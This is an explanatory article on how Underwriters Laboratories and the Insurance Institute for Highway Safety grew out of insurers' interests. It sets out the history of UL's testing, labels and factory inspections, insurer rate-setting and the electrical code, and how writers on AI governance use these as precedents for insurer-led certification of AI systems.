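# Underwriters Laboratories and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety as precedents for AI certification by insurers

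## Why insurers pay for safety testing, and why AI writers cite it

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) are American safety-testing bodies that grew out of the insurance industry. From 1894, when electricity was a new hazard in buildings, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL. Auto insurers founded IIHS in 1959. Although neither body could pass laws, insurers and shops came to expect the UL mark on electrical goods, and carmakers redesigned vehicles to score better in IIHS crash tests. Writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) now cite both as models. They ask whether a test created by insurers could become a practical requirement for AI companies, even if no legislature imposes it. The answer depends largely on why an insurer would pay for a test.

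### How an insurer earns money

An insurer collects premiums from many customers, pays the claims of the few who suffer a loss, and keeps what remains after expenses, along with the return on the money it invests in the meantime. It does well only if it estimates the claims about right. It makes that estimate in underwriting, when it decides whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price. If the price is too low, claims use up the premiums. If it is too high, careful customers leave, while careless ones stay because the policy is still a bargain for them.

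Economists call this drift toward bad customers adverse selection. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect it to be a serious problem for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Two voice agents that give financial advice may look alike to an underwriter even though only one has output filters and a person overseeing it.

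Insurance can also make customers less careful, because someone else will pay for the loss. This effect is called moral hazard. A warehouse owner with full fire cover has less reason to buy sprinklers, and a firm whose policy covers its chatbot's mistakes has less reason to check the chatbot's answers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard in auto insurance. Anyone who wants insurers to act as safety regulators therefore has to show that insurers' precautions prevent more harm than the cover causes. In the studies of pollution insurance that Trout collects, cover for rare disasters such as oil spills seems to reduce harm on balance, while cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes increases it.

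### What an insurer can do about risk

Price is the most familiar tool. An auto insurer charges more to a driver with a history of crashes. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers power plants, adjusts each plant's premium by a factor it determines during inspections. A deductible, the part of a loss the customer must bear, gives policyholders some reason to be careful.

An insurer can also set conditions and refuse a claim if the customer has broken them, or it can refuse to insure the customer. It can inspect before the policy starts or throughout its term. Some auto insurers now monitor driving electronically. Trout describes a study in which safer drivers tended to volunteer for monitoring in the hope of a discount, and then became 30% safer.

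Shared research changes the hazard itself, while insurers' other tools work through policy terms. Malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling confidential claims files after premiums rose in the 1970s. They studied how patients were harmed and used the findings to recommend safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid premiums 15% to 25% lower. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. They add that the project and other insurer efforts are widely believed to have been a major cause of the decline. The two death rates alone cannot establish the cause, but the case does show insurers using research and pricing together.

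All of these tools work less well when the policy covers liability, meaning what the customer owes to other people. A fire insurer needs fewer or smaller fires to lower its losses, but a liability insurer can also help the customer win in court. Trout cites research on cyber insurance by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found insurers hiring lawyers who buried damaging information, lowering the clients' liability but raising the risk of harm. Much of the insurance now offered for AI is liability insurance, so the fire insurers' example applies less well to AI than it first appears to.

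### A mark, a rating and an audit

UL and IIHS do different jobs, and many AI schemes do a third.

UL tests products against written standards, and each product either passes or fails. If a product passes, its maker can put a certification mark on it. Underwriters and shops can then quickly tell that the product meets the minimum. A product that far exceeds the standard gets the same mark as one that barely passes.

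IIHS publishes ratings that let buyers compare cars. A poor rating does not keep a car off the road, but it puts the manufacturer under pressure from rivals with better scores. The institute can also make its tests harder once manufacturers have caught up, whereas a pass mark does not become stricter by itself.

An auditor checks whether a company tests its systems before release, logs incidents and assigns someone to manage the risk, and whether staff follow the documented procedures. A company can pass and receive a certificate without its product having reached any particular score. For example, Trout and colleagues note that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires reliability testing but sets no benchmark. They compare this to checking whether a car has brakes rather than whether it stops within a given distance. An underwriter trying to predict claims would much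 rather know whether it stops within that distance, so the word "certified" can mislead in this field.

### Why insurers fund laboratories jointly

Testing is expensive, and many who don't pay for it also benefit. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a laboratory costs $20 million a year and prevents $100 million in claims, and each insurer's share of the savings equals its share of the market.

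| Hypothetical insurer | Claims saved per year | Cost per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insurer with 10% of the market, paying alone | $10 million | $20 million | loss of $10 million |
| A group with 80% of the market, paying together | $80 million | $20 million | gain of $60 million |
| Each of eight equal members of that group | $10 million | $2.5 million | gain of $7.5 million |
| One insurer with 10% of the market, outside the group | $10 million | nothing | gain of $10 million |

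The insurer with 10% of the market would not build the laboratory alone, but the group would. In this example, the break-even market share is 20%, which is the laboratory's cost divided by the value of the claims it prevents. The last row shows why such groups are hard to hold together. The outsider does better than any member, so every member has a reason to leave and let the others pay. One way to address this is an industry association that collects dues from nearly all insurers.

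Trout and colleagues make the same argument about AI without the arithmetic. They describe pooled incident data and robust technical standards as public goods that competing insurers see little value in funding. Insurers in a new line of insurance also have a reason to keep their data secret, because exclusive data lets them price risks that their competitors cannot. Antitrust law makes it harder for insurers to agree on policy wording and minimum requirements. It has exceptions for pooling loss data, but insurers do not always use them.

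The table overstates how much insurers gain from the laboratory, because it assumes that they keep the savings. They do keep them for a while, since they set this year's premiums using the old level of claims. When policies come up for renewal, competitors undercut one another until most of the $100 million has gone to customers as lower premiums. If insurers earn five cents of profit on each dollar of premium (again an invented figure), a $100 million drop in premiums reduces their profit by $5 million a year. On this reasoning, insurers could conclude that they shouldn't pay to prevent fires. Trout cites Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat, who go further and argue that insurers sometimes deliberately increase risk to keep up demand for insurance. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz dispute this.

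But insurers also have several reasons to prevent losses. An insurer keeps the money it saves by preventing a loss after it has sold the policy. Cheaper cover brings in customers who could not afford it before. Large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it. In a mutual insurer, the customers who pay lower premiums also own the company, so there is no conflict to resolve. Trout's evidence fits this reasoning fairly well. Insurers with a monopoly spend more on preventing losses, as expected, since they share the benefit with no competitor, and nearly all the best-known successes of insurers as quasi-regulators involve mutuals.

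### How a private test becomes a rule

De facto regulation is a private requirement that firms must meet in practice although no law imposes it. Insurance can produce it because people need a policy to do many ordinary things. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) gives the example of buying a house. Most people need a mortgage, which they cannot get without homeowner's insurance. If every insurer also required certified wiring, people would in effect need it to own a home.

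In September 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The paper opens with a more dramatic case. Nearly all major oil ports require ships to carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for most tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports plummeted. Governments made that decision, so it is not an example of private rule-making, but it shows how heavily trade can depend on insurance.

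Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the standard academic case for relying on insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argued that insurers are sometimes better than governments at gathering the information that safety rules require. A condensed version for the Cato Institute adds that government regulators do not earn more for getting the answer right.

A test gains the force of a rule only if customers or lenders insist on insurance, insurers insist on the test, and no large insurer is willing to waive it. Cyber insurance shows how easily the last condition can fail. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at log-in, a standard precaution. But Trout and colleagues argue that underwriters had little leverage to demand such controls while insurers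 were competing hard for customers, and that demanding them earlier might have reduced the surge of ransomware behind the premium swing of 2020 and 2021. Allen reports Schwarcz and Wolff's harsher conclusion that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and let security requirements stay shallow.

### Who draws the comparison with AI

The most persistent advocate of the comparison is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that insures AI agents and requires certification against its own standard as a condition of cover. Fortune (2025) published the comparison when the company launched, citing precedents from Benjamin Franklin's fire insurer to UL. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurers profit from measuring risk accurately, so they will reward developers who build safely, as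 they did with light bulbs and cars. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, and Trout was consulting for it. All three also say that IIHS contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century. That claim should be heavily discounted, since the institute did not exist for more than half of the century.

The company's July 2026 report, whose 37 authors include staff from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, draws a more careful lesson. Trout and colleagues think competition will leave shared safety research underfunded by default, so they call for an industry body similar to IIHS to study AI failures that could hit many policyholders at once. They also take from UL the idea that underwriters can use a recognized standard to judge quickly whether a customer is insurable. The report discloses that three of its authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC, which maintains one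 of the four standards it compares. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry called the report's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

Armilla, a competitor that also sells AI cover, draws a different lesson from the same history. Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, infers from UL that insurers need independent evidence, and argues that no single company should own the criteria. That argument counts against AIUC, which owns its standard. A certification mark covers only the version tested, and Dawson concedes an important difference with AI systems, which can change after deployment and behave differently from one use to another.

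Allen examines what happens when insurers set no standard. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, clauses that remove losses caused by AI from a policy. Allen calls this "regulating by withdrawal". In the CSIS paper, Allen cites IIHS and the fire underwriters' model building codes as evidence that insurers can do better, but argues that they lack the information they need because they cannot see how customers use AI. Allen therefore wants governments to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would check AI systems against safety criteria. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO idea, sponsored the research.

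Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses UL and IIHS to argue against that remedy. Under most IVO proposals, AI developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, who would then have a reason to be lenient. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that the insurer judging the risk would also pay for a mistake. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme catastrophes, which no insurer could afford to cover. His argument also depends on the historical claim that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to fire underwriters, whose own money was at stake.

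## How fire insurers came to back an electrical testing laboratory, 1893 to 1916

William Henry Merrill, the engineer who founded UL, first proposed a testing laboratory to insurers in Boston, who turned it down. Merrill had studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked as an inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, a local association of insurers. New lamps, switches and wires were reaching the market faster than anyone could judge them, so he urged the board to test equipment before the public could buy it. Brearley (1923), in *A Symbol of Safety*, writes that the board did not feel "warranted" in setting up a laboratory, and gives no further reason. The board may have objected to the cost, since Boston's insurers would have paid for tests that insurers everywhere could use.

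### Insurance for the Chicago fair

In 1892, insurance companies considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds of the World's Columbian Exposition, which drew 27 million visitors to Chicago the following year. The buildings had cheap facades of jute and plaster, with miles of electrical wiring behind them. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorized history of Underwriters Laboratories, the insurers remembered the great Chicago fire of 1871. They worried most about the Palace of Electricity, where untried connections lay close to flammable walls.

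The threat alone led Daniel Burnham, the architect in charge of construction, to strengthen the fair's fire department and water supply and adopt stricter inspections than he had planned. The Chicago insurers also asked insurers in Boston for outside expertise, and Merrill soon left for Chicago. He followed the fire patrols around the site and reviewed the wiring, the exhibits and the fire alarms. The insurers then wrote the policies, at least partly because of his inspections.

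It is hard to say how many fires Merrill prevented, because nobody knows how the fair would have gone without him. *Our History*, by UL Research Institutes, one of the three organizations that descend from the original UL, states that the fair ran without a major electrical fire. The authorized history adds that small electrical fires continued. It also describes two other fires. One, in the Cold Storage Building, killed twelve firemen, and investigators traced it to a badly designed smokestack. The other destroyed much of the site in July 1894, after the fair had closed. The history attributes neither to wiring, so they don't count against Merrill's work.

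The insurers' position is clearer. They had leverage over Burnham because the fair needed insurance, but they needed someone who understood electricity. Otherwise they could only refuse a large contract or guess at its price.

### Who paid for the first laboratory

Merrill got to know many electrical manufacturers and contractors at the fair, and they later asked him how to confirm that their products were safe. He opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau on the third floor of a Chicago fire patrol station. Brearley lists its equipment as a bench, a table, some measuring instruments and a few chairs, worth about $350 in all. Merrill had one helper and a clerk.

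Accounts of who backed the bureau differ. The Encyclopedia of Chicago traces UL to the old Chicago Board of Underwriters. UL Research Institutes credits two regional organizations of fire underwriters. The authorized history names stock fire insurers (companies owned by shareholders) and some makers of electrical equipment.

Brearley puts the backers in chronological order, which resolves most of the differences. The work began as a local service for the Chicago Underwriters' Association, which Brearley also calls the Chicago Board. It then expanded to the territory of the Western Union, an insurers' organization unrelated to the telegraph company. Merrill's reports on electrical fires impressed the National Board of Fire Underwriters (NBFU), the association of American stock fire insurers, which added a small allowance. The bureau then took the NBFU's name.

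The manufacturers' share of the funding is uncertain. Brearley does not mention it, and the authorized history gives neither names nor amounts. Manufacturers may have contributed money at the start, or the history's mention of them may refer to the fees they paid for tests. Either way, insurers were the main sponsors. The bureau grew into a joint laboratory in stages, so nobody had to persuade the whole industry at the beginning.

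### From asbestos paper to a national laboratory

Merrill signed the first report on March 24, 1894. It concerned an asbestos paper that its maker claimed was fireproof and did not absorb moisture. Merrill found that the paper was fireproof but absorbed moisture and could not serve as electrical insulation. Because he assessed each claim separately, the report was more useful to an underwriter than a general opinion of the product.

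The same example shows that tests for one hazard can miss another. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) acknowledges in its history that it, the NBFU and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos later proved deadly to people who inhaled it, but fire tests could not have revealed that it causes lung disease. In the same history, UL argues that asbestos also saved many lives by resisting fire, but does not estimate how many.

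In 1895 Merrill's team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 per test. The next large expansion came from acetylene, a gas that people had begun to use for lighting and welding. Early acetylene generators tended to explode. William Robinson, a sprinkler inspector for the Chicago insurers, studied the danger there while other insurers' experts did the same in Boston and Atlanta. Insurers were paying for the same work three times, and the reports began to contradict one another, which made them of little help to an underwriter who had to set one price. The NBFU responded by concentrating the testing in Chicago.

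In November 1901 the bureau became a corporation, Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. Its Illinois charter allowed it to test appliances and to contract with manufacturers about recommending their products to insurers. In 1903 the NBFU provided money for a fireproof building, where visiting architects and builders could see safe construction. UL published its first safety standard in the same year. The standard applied to tin-covered wooden fire doors (Brady 2023, *129 Years*).

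In a 1912 address reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011), NBFU president George Babb explained that the NBFU had paid for UL's buildings and equipment and took no rent or dividends, while manufacturers paid the operating costs of testing their own products. Manufacturers were already paying fees while UL answered to the insurers, so Weil's case against letting AI developers pay their verifiers needs a qualification. The insurers ended their financial support in 1917.

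### One switch in 1916

In 1916, a company that wanted UL's approval for a product, such as a wall switch, first applied for a test and described the product. UL then told the company how many samples to send, and in which sizes. UL often tested many samples of a small device but usually needed only one of a large device. If a machine, such as an industrial boiler, was too big to ship, inspectors traveled to it at the maker's expense.

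The engineers then tried to break the samples. Brearley describes a batch of switches that went through 6,000 operations in UL's New York laboratory, and quotes an engineer who summed up the method as "We give it hell." A product that was safe in 99% of situations could still fail because of the other 1%, since some customers would be careless and some buildings would catch fire. For the same reason, engineers dropped red-hot safes from third-story height onto a pile of bricks and blew flames across roofing samples.

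UL reported its results in a standard form. Its 1911 manual called for the maker's claims, the plan of the investigation, the test record, the product's record in service and the conclusions. Tests took between ten days and six months, and the average in 1916 was one month.

If the switch did well, the engineers recommended it to a council of experts, who had to approve the findings before UL would list the switch. Merrill described the council in a 1914 address to the National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire safety standards (reprinted in Schulte 2012, *Fire Protection History-Part 91*). The council had 22 members from the United States and Canada, including the director of the federal Bureau of Standards. Merrill wanted members with long field experience because he thought they drew better conclusions from laboratory data.

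By 1923 UL had five councils for different kinds of product. The electrical council had 48 members, who came from insurance organizations and from federal, state and city governments. Each member received the full report and voted by letter. UL's rules excluded any official with a personal interest in the decision, so a switch maker could not vote on a competitor's switch.

If the council approved, UL sent a bulletin to its branches and to subscribing insurance organizations, and gave the company the full report. If the switch failed, UL sent the company a detailed explanation and published nothing. An underwriter who didn't find a switch on UL's list therefore had no way to tell whether it had failed or its maker had never applied.

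About half of the products passed, which suggests that UL was not simply selling approvals. Makers paid for the test even if their product failed, and a pass did not bring a higher test fee, which removed the most obvious reason to be lenient. UL still had some financial reason to pass products, because each one that passed could bring in years of inspection and label fees, and a failed product earned UL nothing more unless its maker tried again. But UL made no profit and set its charges at cost, which weakened that incentive.

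Brearley tells of a grateful manufacturer who gave each of four engineers a watch worth a thousand dollars after his device had passed. The engineers handed the watches to UL's president, who made the manufacturer take them back. UL held the copyright to Brearley's book, so the book was unlikely to include stories of engineers keeping such gifts. The council and the written rules are better evidence of impartiality, because they did not depend on every engineer being honest.

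### The label and the factory inspector

A passing report covered only the samples UL tested, so a maker could win approval with well-made switches and then use thinner metal or cheaper rubber in the ones it sold. In 1906 UL introduced its label service to prevent this. A maker could put UL's label on its products only if it accepted continuing inspections at its factory.

Merrill argued in the 1914 speech that testing only samples was unjust to manufacturers as well as users, because competition would then push careful manufacturers to lower their quality to match cheaper competitors. Later checks meant that every company using the label had to meet the same minimum.

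The service began when an engineer visited the switch company's factory to check that it was ready to produce the switch. UL then wrote a handbook specifying the examinations and tests the local inspector was to make, and gave the company a copy. The inspector checked the first batch against the handbook before handing over any labels. After that, inspectors came regularly, usually when a batch was ready to ship and sometimes by surprise. The company could not change the switch, even to improve it, or move production to another factory without consulting UL.

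By 1914 UL's inspectors were visiting about 1,000 factories in about 100 industries, and Merrill said that 60% of UL's work took place outside its laboratories. In some industries UL also collected labeled products that had been in use for a long time and retested them.

In industries with many manufacturers, UL scored each one with demerits. It gave more demerits for failures in important tests, and increased the penalty further once the failure rate passed a set level. In Brearley's roofing example, the level for one test was 6%. A manufacturer whose samples failed 5% of the time received 30 demerits. At 7% it received 48, and UL's engineers looked into the cause. If a manufacturer's total got high enough, UL told it, usually by telegraph, to stop using the label until a special investigation had found the problem. UL also sent each manufacturer a table of the whole industry's scores, with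 code letters in place of names. Each company knew only its own letter, so it could see how it ranked but not which competitor had which score.

The inspections sometimes surprised manufacturers. One company with twelve labeled plants thought UL's visits unnecessary because its own specifications were stricter than UL's. UL's inspectors found that some plants were using the wrong test methods and that none of the company's own inspectors was rejecting defective products. The company took three years to fix everything. This is only one case, and a flattering one for UL, but it supports Merrill's view that good samples and written procedures do not guarantee good products.

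A label almost always cost less than 1% of the product's price. In the early 1920s, a label for a hundred-foot length of flexible cord cost half a cent, and one for a stationary fire extinguisher cost $7.50.

Some manufacturers still resisted. According to Babb's 1912 address, UL and the makers of rubber-covered wire argued for five years before they agreed on terms. In December 1911 a maker of fire hose, the Gutta Percha and Rubber Manufacturing Company, sued the NBFU as a monopoly in restraint of trade. The case was still in its early stages when Babb spoke. Brearley admits that manufacturers resented an outside body that seemed to dictate standards, because they would have to meet those standards to sell in many markets. This suggests that the label was no longer entirely optional.

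The number of labels grew quickly all the same.

| Year | Labels | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First year of the service | a few thousand | Merrill's speech, in Schulte |
| 1912 | 30 million | Merrill's speech, in Schulte |
| 1913 | 40 million | Merrill's speech, in Schulte |
| 1915 | 50 million | Brearley |
| 1922 | more than 500 million | Brearley |

Brearley says UL was issuing 50 million labels a month in 1922, as many as in all of 1915. The authorized history gives the same monthly figure for 1923. Either way, the growth was at least tenfold, but it does not measure safety, because the total rose whenever labeled goods sold well. Every length of cord needed its own label, and even matchboxes carried one. Meanwhile, fires remained very costly. In a 1922 speech, Alvah Small, a UL vice president, put the country's direct fire losses in 1921 at close to $500 million.

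### The mills that insured one another

New England mill owners had been combining insurance with fire prevention for almost sixty years when Merrill reached Chicago. Zachariah Allen had fitted his Rhode Island woolen mill with fire doors and other protection. In 1835 he asked for a lower premium, and his insurer refused. Premiums were rising for every mill owner that year, whatever their record or future risk, according to *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*, from Hagley, a business history museum and library. Allen therefore paid for his own fire protection and also shared the cost of fires at less careful mills.

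Allen and other owners responded by founding their own mutual insurer. The profile *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)* reports that it accepted only factories with adequate fire protection, and that its members had lower premiums and fewer losses. A single company could not afford to replace an entire factory, so Allen organized a second in 1848. Others followed, and the companies divided the insurance of large mills among themselves.

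*The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900) is the fullest early record. Edward Atkinson was president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, which issued its first policies in 1850. As he understood it, the mutuals had set their rates at three-quarters of what stock companies charged for the same property. In its first two calendar years, the Boston company collected $33,320 for $3.32 million of cover, or about 1%. The mutuals could demand more money from their members after a bad year, but none did so between 1850 and 1900, even after the great fires in Chicago in 1871 and Boston in 1872. Their total cover grew from less than $200 million in 1878 to about $1 billion in 1900.

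This is a strong financial record, although it comes from the head of one of the companies. It does not show how much of the success came from preventing fires, because the mutuals chose well-protected mills and turned others away. They would have had lower losses even if they had never given advice. What happened to mills after they joined is better evidence.

Until 1878 a company's president or secretary inspected each mill only about once a year, usually a few weeks before the policy expired. When Atkinson took over that year, he arranged inspections every three months and canceled a large amount of insurance on mills that could not meet a proper standard. He also began to compare losses across ten classes of property. In one class, claims had used up more than 60% of premiums, and in another only 10%. The companies raised rates for the worst classes and required better protection.

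Atkinson then told the other mutuals that automatic sprinklers had to become a condition of insurance, whatever they cost. Some of his colleagues were skeptical and two were firmly opposed. Although the mill owners owned the mutuals, carrying out the rule took twenty years, with more than half of the work done in the first ten.

The mutuals also did research that resembled UL's later work. A chapter on them in the *Yale Readings in Insurance* describes how they traced fires to small causes. In one case, a fire jumped from loom to loom across a weaving room after a bearing overheated. The investigators tested the lubricating oil and found that 24% of it evaporated in ten hours at 140 degrees, a temperature that heavy bearings often reached. They suspected that the vapor carried the flames.

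The company collected oil samples and cost figures from nearly one hundred mills and sent the results to all of them, with numbers in place of names. In 55 similar mills, the average price of oil ranged from 29 cents a gallon to $1.05, with no apparent relation between the price and the amount used. The company told the makers of the dangerous oils that it would warn its members against these oils. The makers threatened to sue, but then changed how they distilled the oil. A year later the company wanted some of the old oil for an experiment and could not find any for sale. Several mills reported that over two years they had saved more on lubricants than they paid for insurance.

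In that case, a warning from the mills' own insurer led to better oil for every buyer, without a label or a law. It worked because the mills bought a great deal of oil and trusted the company that advised them. The mutuals had less success with fire hose. Sellers encouraged owners to hang up cheap hose "to satisfy the insurance inspectors," and much of it proved worthless. The mutuals later adopted a type called "underwriter" hose, which buyers could easily identify. They had also learned that iron fire doors could warp and let a fire through, and had switched to doors of tin-covered wood, which were the subject of UL's first standard in 1903.

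The few mutual companies could visit each of their mills four times a year. UL's backers could not have copied these inspections, because American insurers had more than 30 million policies in force by the early 1920s, many of them on houses and shops. It was far easier to inspect the thousand or so factories that made the switches, wire and extinguishers. An underwriter could then learn something from the label about buildings that nobody from the insurance company would ever enter.

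That approach left out much of what the mutuals controlled. Atkinson thought that nine out of ten large losses came from missing fire equipment or from a lack of care and order in the building. A mutual could spot both problems on its quarterly visit and cancel the policy if the owner did not fix them. UL could certify that a sprinkler or switch worked, but its label did not oblige anyone to install the sprinkler or to clear oily rags away from the switch.

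## How the UL mark became close to compulsory

UL never had the power to stop manufacturers and shops from selling untested, unlabeled switches. But by the early 1920s, an electrician who installed unlabeled equipment risked failing an inspection and raising the customer's insurance bill. After 1970, an employer who used such equipment could be breaking federal rules.

Insurers started the move toward a nearly compulsory UL mark. They paid for the first tests, helped write the wiring rules and charged more for hazardous buildings. People who cite UL as a model for AI tend to credit insurers with the change, but the strongest everyday pressure probably came from electrical inspectors who enforced the wiring rules for city governments.

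### A contract clause from 1899

An insurer could make a list of approved products binding by having its customers write the list into their own contracts. In 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which had grown out of the New England mill mutuals, recommended a standard clause for every contract for electrical work. The clause required the electrician to follow the National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules, as the mutuals printed it, and to use only fittings on the mutuals' approved list.

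Suppose a mill hired an electrician to wire a weaving room. The Code governed how the electrician installed the wires, and the list governed which switches and sockets the electrician could buy. If the electrician fitted a cheap, unlisted socket, that broke the contract. The mill owner could then demand a replacement without proving that the socket was dangerous, and the insurer did not have to sign the contract for this to work.

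The mutuals left room for new products. They revised their lists every quarter, and members could ask for special approval of an unlisted fitting, which the mutuals promised to give freely if the fitting was reliable. Without this exception, the lists would have kept out even switches that were better than the listed ones.

The clause was only advice, and the list belonged to the mutuals rather than to UL. But Merrill's bureau in Chicago was doing similar work, and it published its first list of approved fittings and devices in 1898, according to the reference entry *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. Its reports also influenced manufacturers before the label service existed. In UL's authorized history, Merrill recalls staying up at night to check the first sprinkler reports because he feared that experts in the East would tear them apart. Instead, makers of some of the sprinklers he had criticized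 came to see him and began to improve their products.

### What a hazard cost the owner

Stock companies wrote far more fire insurance than the mill mutuals, and they relied mainly on price. *Fire Insurance in the United States* (2008), by the historian Dalit Baranoff, describes how local boards of insurance agents began to inspect buildings and draw up detailed rating charts in the 1880s. Some boards adopted schedule rating, which charged owners more for each defect, such as a lack of fire doors, and less after improvements. Before that, agents had set rates from their own knowledge of the neighborhood.

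One old schedule added 50 cents to the rate if a stovepipe passed through a window or roof, but only 15 cents for an earthenware chimney. Insurers usually quoted annual rates per $100 of cover. On that basis, the stovepipe cost the owner of a $2,000 policy $10 a year, and the chimney cost $3. The owner could compare the $7 saving with the price of an earthenware chimney without knowing anything about fire. For a factory with $100,000 of cover, the same stovepipe would have cost $500 a year.

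Electrical equipment affected rates too. Brearley writes that a bad installation could keep an owner from getting the best insurance rate. It is hard to say how much a single unlisted switch added to a premium. If the charge resembled the one for stovepipes, it would have mattered much more to a factory or a department store than to a family in a small house.

In 1893 F. C. Moore introduced the Universal Mercantile Schedule. Variations of it later became the basis of rating schedules in almost half the states, according to the actuarial paper *Fire Insurance Ratemaking*.

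### Why owners could not shop around

The owner of a large building could rarely avoid a surcharge by changing insurers, because fire insurers set rates together. They first tried to do so nationally in 1866, when 75 companies formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters (NBFU), but competition had broken the agreement by 1870. Rates were too low to cover the losses from the Chicago fire of 1871, which bankrupted 68 insurers. Policyholders in the city recovered only about 40% of what their insurers owed them. The NBFU tried again to set national rates but failed. In 1877 it left rates to local boards of agents, and by the mid-1880s these boards operated as cartels in cities across the country.

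According to Baranoff, the local cartels lasted because a large building needed many insurers. Companies rarely risked more than $10,000 on one property, because a single fire could destroy a whole district. A large commercial building might therefore need 20 or more insurers, each covering $1,000 or $2,000. If one agent offered to ignore the building's bad wiring, the owner still had to buy the rest of the cover from companies whose agents charged the agreed rate. Those agents could also stop sharing business with the price-cutter. The owner of a small house needed only one insurer and may have had a better chance of finding an exception.

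The cartel raised prices, but it also let agents pool what they knew and pay for inspections that no company could have afforded alone. Higher rates also left insurers better prepared for disaster. They paid about 90% of claims after both the Baltimore fire of 1904 and the San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906.

### The fight over collective rates

Many policyholders saw only the higher prices. Ohio outlawed price agreements among insurers in 1885, and 19 states had such laws by 1906. Insurers got around them by setting up private rating bureaus, which issued officially "advisory" rates.

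After the San Francisco fire, states began to supervise collective rates instead of banning them. Kansas gave its insurance commissioner power over rates in 1909, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that state rate-setting was often imprecise. New York legislators investigated fire insurance in 1910 and 1911, hoping to find profiteering, but found mostly modest profits. The investigators recommended that insurers keep setting rates together. The law that followed required companies to charge the same rates for the same types of property.

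By the early 1920s nearly 30 states regulated rates in some form. Laws like New York's made it harder for an insurer to quietly drop a surcharge for a favored customer. The insurers' cartel now had government support, which complicates the idea that private insurers acted as regulators on their own.

Insurers continued to set prices collectively even after they lost in the Supreme Court. The federal government had brought an antitrust case against the South-Eastern Underwriters Association, which set rates in several southern states. In 1944 the Court decided that federal antitrust law applied to insurance. Insurers then lobbied for the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which Congress passed in 1945. The act left insurance regulation mainly to the states and gave insurers a limited exemption from antitrust law.

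In 1946 the association of state insurance commissioners adopted model laws that required insurers to get a state's approval before using a rate. Baranoff writes that most of the industry supported the requirement as a way to prevent competition. The system weakened only after a Senate subcommittee began investigating the bureaus in 1959 and concluded that competition should be the main regulator. Some states then made it easier for insurers to depart from the bureaus' rates. By the 1970s, insurers could choose whether to use those rates.

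### A shared code, and the agreement of 1914

Insurers could also influence electrical equipment through the rules for installing it. They were already using an underwriters' code in 1896, when Pierce and Richardson published a commentary on it. The commentary's publisher said that insurance companies looked to the code for guidance "without knowing why or wherefore."

There were too many electrical codes by the end of the century, when PASS National counts more than five nationally recognized standards. In 1896 several national organizations held a joint conference to write a single set of rules. They sent a draft to about 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, debated the comments and completed the National Electrical Code in 1897. The NBFU adopted it in place of its own rules. Insurers and the electrical industry therefore wrote the Code together from the start.

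According to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*, an underwriters' association sponsored the Code until 1911, when the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) took over. Four UL presidents have chaired the Code committee. Merrill was an NFPA officer for much of the decade before the transfer and served as its president in 1910 and 1911.

The Code is a model code, so it is binding only where a government adopts it. When a city adopted it, rules that insurers had helped write became local law. They then applied to every new electrical installation within their scope, whether or not the owner had insurance.

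In 1914 UL, the NBFU and the NFPA signed a memorandum that divided their work. All three would continue to help prepare rules for installing equipment that affected the risk of fire, but UL alone would decide whether a device was technically suitable. For example, the Code covered how an electrician should install a wall switch, while UL judged the switch itself.

The division avoided duplicate tests and conflicting verdicts, which had troubled insurers during the acetylene scare. It also gave one laboratory a great deal of power. A manufacturer who thought UL had judged a switch unfairly could not expect a second opinion from the NBFU or the NFPA.

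### Inspectors and dealers

A city's electrical inspector could see whether an electrician had run a wire properly, but could not judge its rubber insulation. Brearley points out that the average inspector had no laboratory, no time for tests and no training in how to do them. Inspectors therefore concentrated on the installation and relied on UL's label for the materials, a responsibility Brearley says they were glad to leave to UL.

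Inspectors looked for the label, so contractors bought labeled goods. The pressure on contractors was stronger because they had to satisfy both the insurer's inspector and the city's. Wholesalers often knew little about the quality of what they sold, but they noticed that labeled goods sold more easily and preferred to stock them. A manufacturer without the label then had trouble reaching customers.

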